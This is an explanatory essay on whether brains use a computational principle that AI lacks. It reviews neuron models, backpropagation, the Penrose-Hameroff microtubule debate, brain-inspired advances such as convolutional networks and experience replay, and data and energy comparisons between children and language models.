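# Is There an Undiscovered Biological Trick That Would Give AI New Capabilities?

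## What would count as an undiscovered biological trick?

Brains and modern AI systems both learn by adjusting the connections between a very large number of parts, but they differ in most other ways. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, learns a good deal from little experience, and keeps learning for life. Some researchers infer that brains use a computational principle that AI lacks, and that finding it would give machines new capabilities. Others think AI already has the essential principles, or that engineers will find equivalents without help from biology.

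We can call the supposed missing principle a biological trick. The search for one belongs to a field called NeuroAI. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* describes two kinds of work in this field. Some researchers use artificial networks as models of the brain, and others adapt findings about the brain to build better AI. People looking for a trick are doing the second kind.

### Neurons, real and artificial

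A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and passes signals on. The signals arrive mostly on its branches, called dendrites. If they excite the cell enough, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a junction called a synapse, where the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make that cell more or less likely to fire. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and much of learning consists of these changes.

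An artificial neural network keeps only a sketch of this. Each of its units computes

y = f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The xᵢ are numbers from other units. Each weight wᵢ sets how much its input counts, and a negative weight makes the input count against firing. The number b raises or lowers the threshold. The function f makes the result nonlinear, for instance by passing positive numbers on and turning negative ones into zero. Without that nonlinearity, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can.

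The output y roughly corresponds to how fast a neuron fires. Some real neurons encode information in their firing rate. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires more the further the animal's body stretches. The formula leaves out the timing of individual spikes, the shape of the cell and nearly all of its chemistry.

A network starts with random weights. Training it by gradient descent means running it on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The hard part is finding the right direction for each weight. One could nudge a single weight, run the network again and see whether the error fell, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for one round of corrections. Backpropagation gets the same information for all the weights in one pass backwards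 through the layers, using an amount of computation comparable to running the network forwards. Neuroscientists dispute whether brains do anything like it.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are networks of this kind with billions of weights or more. Nearly all of them use an architecture called the transformer, in which each word draws information from the words before it, and the network calculates for each text how much to draw from each one. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the progress has come from scaling, which means using more computation, data and weights with broadly the same method. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out how little the transformer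 resembles a brain, since it has no internal dynamics and cannot tell time. So a system evidently doesn't need to resemble the brain to be highly capable. This doesn't settle whether the brain contains something that would improve transformers.

### Three tests

A candidate has to pass all of these to count as an undiscovered biological trick:

1. It operates in brains.
2. Current AI has no functional equivalent.
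3. Engineers can separate it from living tissue, and it would give AI abilities that existing methods would not reach at feasible cost.

"Functional equivalent" is the phrase most open to argument. For example, a person can remember an event after experiencing it once. A language model's weights don't change while someone uses it, but the software around the model can save notes to a file and retrieve them later. Whether this is a functional equivalent depends on whether it does the same job about as well and as efficiently, even if the mechanism is very different.

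A discovery also stops qualifying once engineers use it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system of cats works through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Their finding would have passed every test around 1960, but it fails today because convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, use a simplified version of this arrangement.

Copying a whole brain would not count either. A simulation detailed enough to think might have every ability of the original without its builders understanding any of them, so they would have no principle to use in a different design.

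A known principle that nobody has scaled up is a different case. Backpropagation was once an example. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published their influential paper on it in 1986, but according to Quanta Magazine, networks reached three layers only in the 1990s, and dozens or hundreds only in the 2010s, after computer scientists had learned to run many calculations at once on smaller chips. The distinction matters for forecasting because a company can plan when to buy more computing power, but not when to make a discovery.

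### What a trick could change

If the physics of the brain is computable, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate a piece of brain tissue to any desired accuracy. It could reproduce random events in the tissue by drawing random numbers with the same statistics. On this assumption, an ordinary computer could in principle do anything a brain does. A biological trick could only change how many operations or examples, or how much energy or time, a task requires.

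The amount of computation a method needs can determine whether it is practical, though, as the fast Fourier transform illustrates. A Fourier transform takes a signal, such as a recording of a chord, and works out how much of each frequency it contains. For N samples, it computes N frequencies, each a weighted sum over all the samples, so the direct method takes about N² steps. The fast method exploits a regularity in the weights. It splits the samples into even-numbered and odd-numbered halves, transforms each separately, and combines the results in roughly N further steps. It repeats this on each half, and so on, until only single samples remain, which takes about log₂N rounds of N steps each.

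For a million samples, the direct method needs about 10¹² steps. The fast method needs twenty rounds of a million steps, or 2 × 10⁷, which is fifty thousand times fewer. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the direct method takes about 17 minutes and the fast one takes a fiftieth of a second. Both methods give the same answer, so the fast one made nothing newly computable, but it made a great deal of signal processing practical for the first time. Backpropagation did something similar for training, compared with nudging the weights one at a time.

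A trick that improved data efficiency, the amount of ability a learner gains from a given amount of experience, could let AI learn subjects with few examples, even if it made no calculation faster. Money cannot always buy more examples. If only a thousand people have ever had a rare disease, a learner that needs a million cases is useless, but one that needs fifty is not.

People sometimes respond with the universal approximation theorems, which seem to show that ordinary networks need nothing more. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proved that a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired when each input lies between 0 and 1. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved a broader result, provided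 "sufficiently many hidden units are available".

That condition matters a great deal. With a single input, one unit can produce a step up and another a step down, which together make a bump, and enough bumps side by side will trace any curve. But for an image of 100 pixels, each with ten levels of brightness, a crude tiling would need a bump for every one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible images, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer networks need vastly fewer units because real images have structure. The theorems rule out the idea that artificial units are too simple to represent what a brain computes from a given input. They don't guarantee that a network of practical size will be enough, that gradient descent will find the right weights, or that a realistic number of examples will determine them. A biological trick would make its difference by reducing the units, data or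 training needed.

### The dissent of Penrose and Hameroff

Hameroff and Penrose (2014) argue in *Consciousness in the universe* that human understanding depends on a non-computable physical process, meaning one that no computer could reproduce, however long it ran. If they are right, the brain has abilities that conventional AI could not acquire.

Their case begins with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system containing a moderate amount of arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. The sentence amounts to "I am not provable in this system". A proof of it would make it false, so a consistent system has no such proof, and the sentence is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem-producing machine is a system of this sort. He reasoned that a human can see that the machine's unprovable sentence is true, so the human mind is not that machine.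 Adding the sentence to the machine as an axiom does not avoid the problem, because the enlarged machine has a new unprovable sentence. Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994 and drew conclusions about physics from it.

The argument's weak point is consistency. A person can be sure that the Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that such a system cannot establish its own consistency. So if human minds are formal systems, they cannot establish their own consistency either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports Lucas's reply that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. This describes people reasonably well but is far from proving that they are consistent. Paul Benacerraf added that the mind's program might be too complicated for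 anyone to write out its Gödel sentence. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* offers general theorems against both Lucas and Penrose, and concludes, as Gödel did, that Gödel's results alone do not show that the mind is non-mechanical.

Hameroff and Penrose locate the physical process in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of the scaffolding inside cells. In their theory, the proteins enter quantum superpositions, in which a system is in several alternative states at once. Each superposition collapses by itself after a time τ ≈ ħ/E_G, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is an energy that depends on how differently the alternatives distribute their mass. The collapse is supposed to supply the non-computable step. They say this goes beyond quantum computing. It has to, because an ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can by simulating it,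 only very slowly.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such superpositions could last. A superposition is destroyed by any interaction with its surroundings that differs between the superposed states, an effect called decoherence. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would each be on both sides of its membrane at once, and nearby ions and water molecules would end that state within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. He calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take much longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second.

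In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński dropped the claim of quantum superposition in firing neurons, which the theory does not need, but defended it in microtubules. Tegmark had assumed that the superposed states were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. The theory calls for a separation about the size of an atomic nucleus, some seven orders of magnitude smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculated that superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds if ordered water and a protein gel shield the microtubules. *Quantum Models of Mind* later reported an error in how Tegmark's critics had treated temperature.

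Experiments have not settled whether quantum effects in microtubules contribute to consciousness. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, describe studies in which microtubules passed energy over about 6.6 nanometres, further than classical models predict, but call the link between this effect and the mind speculative. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, is more favourable to the idea, partly because of evidence that inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism.

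Even long-lasting superpositions would show only that a quantum process occurs in the brain. The claim that this process is non-computable would still rest on the argument from Gödel and an unconfirmed theory of collapse. It seems much safer to assume that brain physics is computable, in which case a biological trick could change only the resources a capability requires.

### Where a trick could lie

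The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing anything that computes, and *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that AI researchers should use them. The computational level is the system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and the form in which it represents information. The implementation level is the physical system that carries out the procedure. In the Fourier example, the goal is to find the frequencies, the direct and fast methods are two algorithms for finding them, and either could be carried out on a chip or on paper.

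In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues look to neuroscience for goals and algorithms and care much less about the physical mechanism. They contrast this with the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to reverse-engineer neural circuits in detail, and with neuromorphic computing, which builds machines that mimic such circuits. They study the brain because the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains few that work, so a working example is valuable. Insights about goals or algorithms can be used in machines because they don't depend on biological tissue. But physical mechanisms can also be worth copying. If brains save energy by storing information in the same place where they process it, engineers could build that physical layout in silicon.

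For an engineer it is more useful to ask which part of an AI system would have to change. There are five candidates.

| Place | In today's AI | What a trick there might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | A weighted sum and a bend | Units that do more with their inputs, as dendrites may |
| Learning rule | Gradient descent with backpropagation | Learning from fewer examples, or without losing older knowledge |
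| Architecture | Mostly transformers | A starting layout that makes important things quick to learn |
| Training signal | Predicting text, human ratings, checkable answers | Built-in drives that steer a learner towards useful experience |
| Hardware | Chips that move data between memory and processor | Storage and computation in the same place |

Units, learning rules and training signals are divisions of an artificial system, and a mechanism in the brain may not fit into just one of them. Neuromodulators, for example, are chemicals that spread widely through the brain and help it adapt to new situations over seconds to minutes. One could model them as a change to any of the three. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle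 University, is more hopeful, and thinks researchers can write algorithms that do what these molecules do without reproducing the chemistry.

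## Has brain research produced advances in AI before?

Engineers have borrowed from brain science since the 1940s. Their record shows roughly how much biological findings have contributed to working machines, and so how much to expect from a new finding. Accounts of this history repeatedly cite the same few cases: the artificial neuron, the convolutional network, temporal-difference learning, experience replay and attention.

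### From the neuron to the perceptron

By the early 1940s physiologists knew that a nerve pulse is all-or-none, so a stronger stimulus produces more pulses but not larger ones. They also knew that a neuron combines many inputs before it fires, and that some inputs inhibit it. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts reduced these facts to a unit that outputs 1 when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active, and 0 otherwise. A unit with two excitatory inputs computes "A and B" if its threshold is two, and "A or B" if its threshold is one. A unit with a threshold of zero and one inhibitory input computes "not A". Networks of such units can compute any logical function. McCulloch and Pitts ignored firing rates and chemistry, and they gave the connections fixed strengths, so their networks could not learn.

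The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning in 1958. His perceptron compares its output y with the right answer t after each example, and changes every weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − y)xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. If the answer was right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the weights on its active inputs go up. Mathematicians soon proved that this rule finds weights that classify every example correctly, provided such weights exist.

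For some very simple tasks, no suitable weights exist. Suppose a unit should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and that it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ. θ must be at least zero, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ for the unit to fire on either input alone. But then their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and interest in neural networks collapsed for years. According to The Transmitter's history of the field, the idea that synapses are the adjustable part of a network outlasted the perceptron's design.

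An extra layer of units solves the problem. Rosenblatt's rule can't train that layer, because it needs the correct output for each unit, and nobody knows that for a unit in the middle of a network. Backpropagation can, but it uses slopes, which measure how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. An all-or-none unit has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, where its output jumps. So engineers replaced the jump with a smooth curve, abandoning the all-or-none firing that McCulloch and Pitts had taken from physiology. The method itself is an application of the chain rule of calculus. Hassabis and colleagues stress that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first saw what it meant for intelligence, which may be true.

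### Convolutional networks

In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel published their first recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each cell had a receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which light affected it. In what they called simple cells, this patch had a region where light excited the cell next to regions where light inhibited it, so the cell responded best to a bar or edge at one angle in one place. In 1962 they described complex cells, which respond to a bar at a particular angle anywhere within a larger patch. They suggested that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at neighbouring positions.

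Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this scheme into a network called the neocognitron in 1980. One layer detects features, as simple cells do. Each unit in the next layer responds if any detector in its neighbourhood is active, as complex cells do. Further pairs of layers repeat the process over larger areas. Fukushima also gave all the detectors for a given feature the same weights, with each detector covering a different part of the image. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the layout and the shared weights but trained the network with backpropagation. It learned to read handwritten digits from American postcodes.

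The shared weights save an enormous amount. Take an image of 16 × 16 pixels and a layer that looks for one feature, say a vertical edge, everywhere in it. A window of 5 × 5 pixels fits into the image in 12 × 12 positions, so the layer has 144 units. The number of weights to learn depends on how the units connect to the image:

| Design | 16 × 16 image | 1,000 × 1,000 image |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit sees the whole image | 36,864 | about 990 billion |
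| Each unit sees its own 5 × 5 patch | 3,600 | about 25 million |
| The same, with one shared set of weights | 25 | 25 |

Sharing weights reduces how many numbers the network has to learn from the training examples, though the small network still performs all 3,600 multiplications. Every image now supplies 144 patches for learning the same 25 weights, so an edge in one corner helps train the detector for the other corners too. LeCun's digit reader had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent numbers to learn, from about 7,300 training images.

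Convolutional networks took their small windows and layered layout from research on the cat's visual system, but not their weight sharing, which applies the same detector at every position. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, points out that weight sharing assumes receptive fields are shifted copies of one another, and that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradicted this. In 1959 they had found simple cells with lopsided flanks, cells with only two regions instead of three, and receptive fields that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. This variation isn't decisive by itself, because a convolutional layer contains detectors for many features, and the cells might have been detecting different ones. A 1974 result is stronger evidence. It showed that receptive fields grow larger with distance from the centre of gaze, so a cell at the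 edge of vision can't be a shifted copy of one at the centre. Biologists also know of no way for a brain to copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of others.

Sharing one detector across a whole image works because a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a detector that is useful in one place is useful everywhere. Fukushima could have reached that idea without any brain recordings, but the recordings gave him the design of the network that used it. Even then, convolutional networks took over computer vision only after 2012, when researchers could train them on more than a million labelled photographs with fast graphics chips.

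Neuroscientists have since used these networks to model the visual cortex, with limited success. As Gershman notes, even sophisticated models leave much of the cells' activity unexplained, so the early visual areas might still contain something that engineers have not used.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

A dog that has learned to expect food after a bell will salivate at the bell. If a light then regularly comes before the bell, the dog begins to salivate at the light, although food has never directly followed the light. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and it was hard to explain with theories in which animals learn only from actual rewards.

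Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who were developing reinforcement learning (methods by which a program learns to act so as to gain the most reward over time), found an answer. In temporal-difference learning, the learner adjusts each prediction towards the next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome:

V ← V + α(r + V′ − V)

Here V is the reward expected now, r is any reward that arrives in the next step, V′ is the reward expected after that step, and α is the learning rate. (Most versions also discount V′ slightly.) Suppose the bell already predicts 1 unit of food, the light predicts nothing, and α is ½. When the light comes on and the bell follows, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, so the light's value rises to ½ because of the bell alone, before any food arrives. If the food then fails to come, the bell's value falls to ½.

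Programs based on temporal-difference learning and related methods later reached expert play in backgammon and Go. Hassabis and colleagues count the method as a success for neuroscience because its development was closely connected to research on conditioning. Gershman points out that Sutton and Barto published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on largely the same data, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. He argues that if the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they should have found it in 1981. The difference by 1990 was that they had worked out the engineering problem.

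This shows that the animal data were not sufficient, but not that they didn't help. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program is better evidence that engineers could have managed without the data. It already adjusted its rating of a position towards its ratings of later positions, and Samuel was trying to win at draughts, not to model animal learning.

The famous biological result came later, in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the algorithm with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in reward and movement. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. The bracketed term in the formula follows the same pattern. It is positive for a pleasant surprise, zero when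 all goes as expected, and negative for a disappointment. Neuroscientists could recognise the pattern because engineers had already written the formula.

### Experience replay

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score. It combined a convolutional network with a form of temporal-difference learning, a pairing that tends to be unstable. Consecutive frames look much alike, and a network that trains on them in order keeps adapting to its current situation at the expense of what it learned before. DQN therefore used experience replay, which meant storing its experiences and training on random samples from the last million frames. This made successive training examples nearly unrelated and let the network learn from each experience several times. In their 2015 paper on DQN, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues reported a score of about 317 in the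 game Breakout with replay and about 10 without it.

Brains seem to do something similar. When a rat sleeps after running through a maze, its hippocampus, a structure needed for new memories of events, reactivates patterns of activity from the run. In an influential 1995 theory, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores individual events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes new memories with old ones. Hassabis and colleagues say that such theories directly inspired experience replay.

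Long-Ji Lin, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a method called "experience replay" in 1992, three years before McClelland's theory, as a way to get more learning out of each experience. DeepMind's researchers cited both lines of work, and Demis Hassabis had written his doctorate on memory and the hippocampus, so neuroscience may well have persuaded them to try the method again. That would be a real contribution, though a smaller one than supplying the method. DQN also differed from the biology in that it shuffled the events it replayed, whereas the hippocampus often replays them in sequence, and this shuffling was a large part of the reason for using replay.

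### Attention and the transformer

Primates move their gaze and attention from place to place instead of processing everything in view equally, which saves effort and filters out irrelevant detail. Some AI researchers copied this directly by building networks that process an image one region at a time and select which region to process next.

The attention mechanism in today's language models came from work on machine translation. Early translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network refer back to all the source words each time it produced a word of the translation. Bahdanau later traced the idea to translation exercises at school, in which a pupil's eyes move back and forth between two texts, so a human habit helped inspire it rather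 than a finding about the brain.

Google researchers built the transformer around this operation in 2017. For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much word i should draw from word j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

weight of j for i ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

The number d is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps long lists from producing extreme scores. The network scales the weights so they add up to one, then gives word i the weighted average of the values. In "the cup fell and it broke", the word "it" might draw mostly on "cup". The designers also dropped the word-by-word processing of earlier language networks so that chips could handle all the words of a training text at once.

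Attention in transformers is much less closely related to the brain than its name suggests. An animal's attention saves work by ignoring most things, whereas a standard transformer compares every word with every earlier one. For a text of 1,000 words, that is about half a million comparisons each time it performs the operation.

### Did neuroscience drive AI?

Hassabis and colleagues hold that deep learning and reinforcement learning both have roots in neuroscience, and that its later influence on AI often went unacknowledged. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues call neuroscience "an important driver" of progress in AI, a phrase they changed to "an essential driver" in the version published in 2023. The 27 authors include LeCun and Bengio, who took part in two of the advances described above and presumably know what influenced them, but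 the group was also arguing for research funding.

Gershman replies that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that ideas mostly flowed the other way. For example, neuroscientists borrowed from information theory for their accounts of efficient coding, and from statistical decision theory for their models of how animals weigh evidence.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as neuroscience than about what happened. Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience to include psychology, which makes temporal-difference learning a clear success for neuroscience. Gershman says that psychology had a weak influence and that biology played very little role.

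His reading is stronger on the details. The weight sharing contradicted the biology, the dopamine results came after the algorithm, and almost nothing in the transformer came from the brain. But he examined only convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, and set aside McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt as a source of general ideas. Their general idea, that many simple units can learn by adjusting their connections, is the foundation of the rest of the field. It is hard to see where engineers in the 1940s would have found it except in the brain.

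In all of these cases, engineers took an arrangement or a hint from the brain, not a finished algorithm, and worked out the rest, often by dropping something biologists had established. A new biological trick would probably be similarly incomplete. Or, like the dopamine signal, it might become recognisable only after someone had invented it independently, and by then AI would already have it.

These are the famous successes, though, and we can infer little from them about the odds for the next attempt. Etter (2025) acknowledges in *The brain as a blueprint* that attempts to build neuroscience into artificial networks have a long history of failure. He suggests that they often failed because biologists understood too little of the computation involved. That may be true of many of them, but the same explanation could be used to excuse almost any failure.

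### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued more generally that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He said this helps at first but later holds back progress, and a general method that can use more computation eventually wins. In 1997, a chess computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in speech recognition, Go and computer vision. Sutton thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a machine discover those contents for itself.

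People often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" against brain-inspired AI, but it applies to some biological tricks much more than to others. His reasoning counts against an innate layout that encodes facts about the world, but it favors a better learning rule if that rule improves with more computation. Sutton's best-known algorithm, temporal-difference learning, has roots in the study of animals.

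The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that AI still relied on human ingenuity. He said people had designed shift invariance into convolutional networks because learning it would have taken the networks far more computation. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling added that the lesson depends on plentiful data, and that built-in assumptions matter when data are scarce.

A 2020 Google experiment supports both Sutton and Welling. The researchers applied a transformer, which has few of the assumptions built into a convolutional network, to images. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about 1.3 million images, but better than the best of them after training on 300 million. The assumption Fukushima had built in helped when training images were limited, but a laboratory with enough images could do without it.

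Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, raised a different objection in an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT. He said that making transformers larger definitely does not solve every problem, and recalled defending computational neuroscience at a conference against computational neuroscientists who despaired that AI had become "just a scale game".

Another common argument is that AI need not resemble a brain, because aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* answers that the Wright brothers studied how birds fly, and that many AI researchers want to match human intelligence, whereas aircraft designers aren't trying to match bird flight. The point about the Wright brothers fits the history of AI well, but it offers limited support for NeuroAI because their successors learned mostly from wind tunnels.

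### How researchers see the relation now

In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra used citations to trace what neuroscience and AI take from each other. He found that the connection is narrow but gaining momentum. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience consists of classical concepts. In his view, the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience, though no artificial system yet matches the brain's efficiency and flexibility.

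Two commentaries in The Transmitter dispute how well citations measure neuroscience's influence on AI. One argues that citations may understate it, because people carry ideas between fields, as Hassabis did. The other points to the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers. Citation counts can certainly miss influence that nobody recorded. The number of papers, however, reflects how much researchers are trying and doesn't measure how many of their designs anyone uses.

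Others expect less from neuroscience. Daniel Yamins, who studies artificial networks as models of the brain, argued in an article from Stanford that AI algorithms don't need to follow the latest insights from neuroscience, and that the two fields should be able to develop independently. In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray argues that engineers usually solve the hard problems first and neuroscientists use the solutions afterwards. Neuroscientists may come to use the transformer in the same way. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) calls it the best available computational model of language and reasoning, though few neurobiologists treat it as a template for the brain.

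David Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, holds an academic post at Stanford, and co-wrote the paper with Zador and colleagues. His interview in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) covers how neuroscience and AI diverged and where they might still meet. According to the caption of its illustration, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal secrets to AI in the long term. The long term can mean decades. Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings came thirty years before LeCun's digit reader and more than fifty before convolutional networks took over computer vision.

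## What do brains still do better than AI?

A biological trick would have to explain something that brains do and AI does not, and fewer such things remain than before. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name has helped solve mathematical problems that had long been open. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It is now hard to argue that AI lacks abstract reasoning or can't cope with unfamiliar puzzles.

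Brains still outperform AI mostly in efficiency and adaptability. They learn from less data, use less power, keep learning, and handle unfamiliar physical situations better.

### Data efficiency

A 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). That is generous, since estimates run from about two to seven million words a year. Language models train on tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the amount of training data for 23 models released between 2023 and 2025. The smallest set had 300 billion tokens, or 3,000 for each word the child has heard. Llama 3, released by Meta in 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion, or 156,000 for each word. The gap has grown because developers kept adding data.

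So the ratio partly reflects how much data developers chose to use, which may be more than their models needed. A fairer test is to train a model on about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. *Baby Scale* (2026) did this with transcripts of videos recorded around children aged six months to three years. With more text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text did. The results also varied substantially between children's datasets.

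*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compares how children and language models progress as they learn words. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million weights, on 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, and measured how well the models predicted 609 common early words. Children learned more from each new stretch of experience than from the one before, but the models didn't. This could mean that children learn how to learn words, though it could also reflect a brain that is still maturing.

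Words are only part of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated the visual part from the optic nerves, which have about two million fibres between them. He assumed that each fibre carries about one byte a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

2 × 10⁶ × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At four bytes per token, Llama 3's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this estimate a four-year-old has received almost twice as much data as the model. The estimate for the child is rough, and an earlier version assumed ten times as many bytes per second.

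The independent writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, considers the raw rate meaningless because most of what reaches the eye is predictable from what reached it a moment before. Estimates of an image's useful content are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Suppose a child sees one really new scene every ten seconds, worth 500 tokens. Four years of that is about 2.9 billion tokens, and Llama 3's training data is again larger, this time by a factor of more than 5,000. Gwern adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If the missing data came through the senses, losing one should do far more damage.

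Evolution also gives the child a head start. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, about 80,000 times less than the text used to train Llama 3. That is too small to store the equivalent of all the text a child never reads. But the genome could hold a small amount of information that makes learning much faster, and that information would be a candidate for the trick.

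The model also covers much more material than any child has learned. A quarter of Llama 3's training data was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was multilingual text. The table shows how much the ratio changes under each of these choices.

| What one counts | Model's data for each unit of the child's |
|---|---|
| Tokens, against words heard by 13 | 156,000 |
| Words, against words heard by 13 | 117,000 |
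| Bytes of text, against bytes through the optic nerves by age 4 | 0.5 |
| Tokens, against new visual scenes by age 4 | 5,400 |
| Tokens, against words heard by 13, if the model knows 1,000 times as much | 156 |

The last two rows use invented round numbers, but a factor in the hundreds or thousands is easier to defend than either extreme. Breadth of knowledge can't explain the whole gap. *Baby Scale* points out that models need many orders of magnitude more words than a child hears before they do anything useful at all. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, a company founded to close the gap estimates it at a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000. That is roughly what you get by counting only words.

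Some comparisons show no gap. Gwern cites an experiment that compared the vision of newborn chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a transformer, and another in which language models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. Overall, he finds artificial networks roughly as good as people or animals at learning from small amounts of data in narrow, like-for-like tests, but is puzzled that they need so much data in training. A possible explanation is that a model learns slowly at first and picks up new things quickly once trained. A newborn child is not untrained in the same sense, so the result depends a good deal on when one starts measuring.

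That is also why researchers keep testing small training sets. The annual BabyLM contest limits the training data for its standard entries to 100 million or 10 million words (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

### Energy

A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of processor time on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to 21.6 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, or about as much as 6,000 brains use in 20 years.

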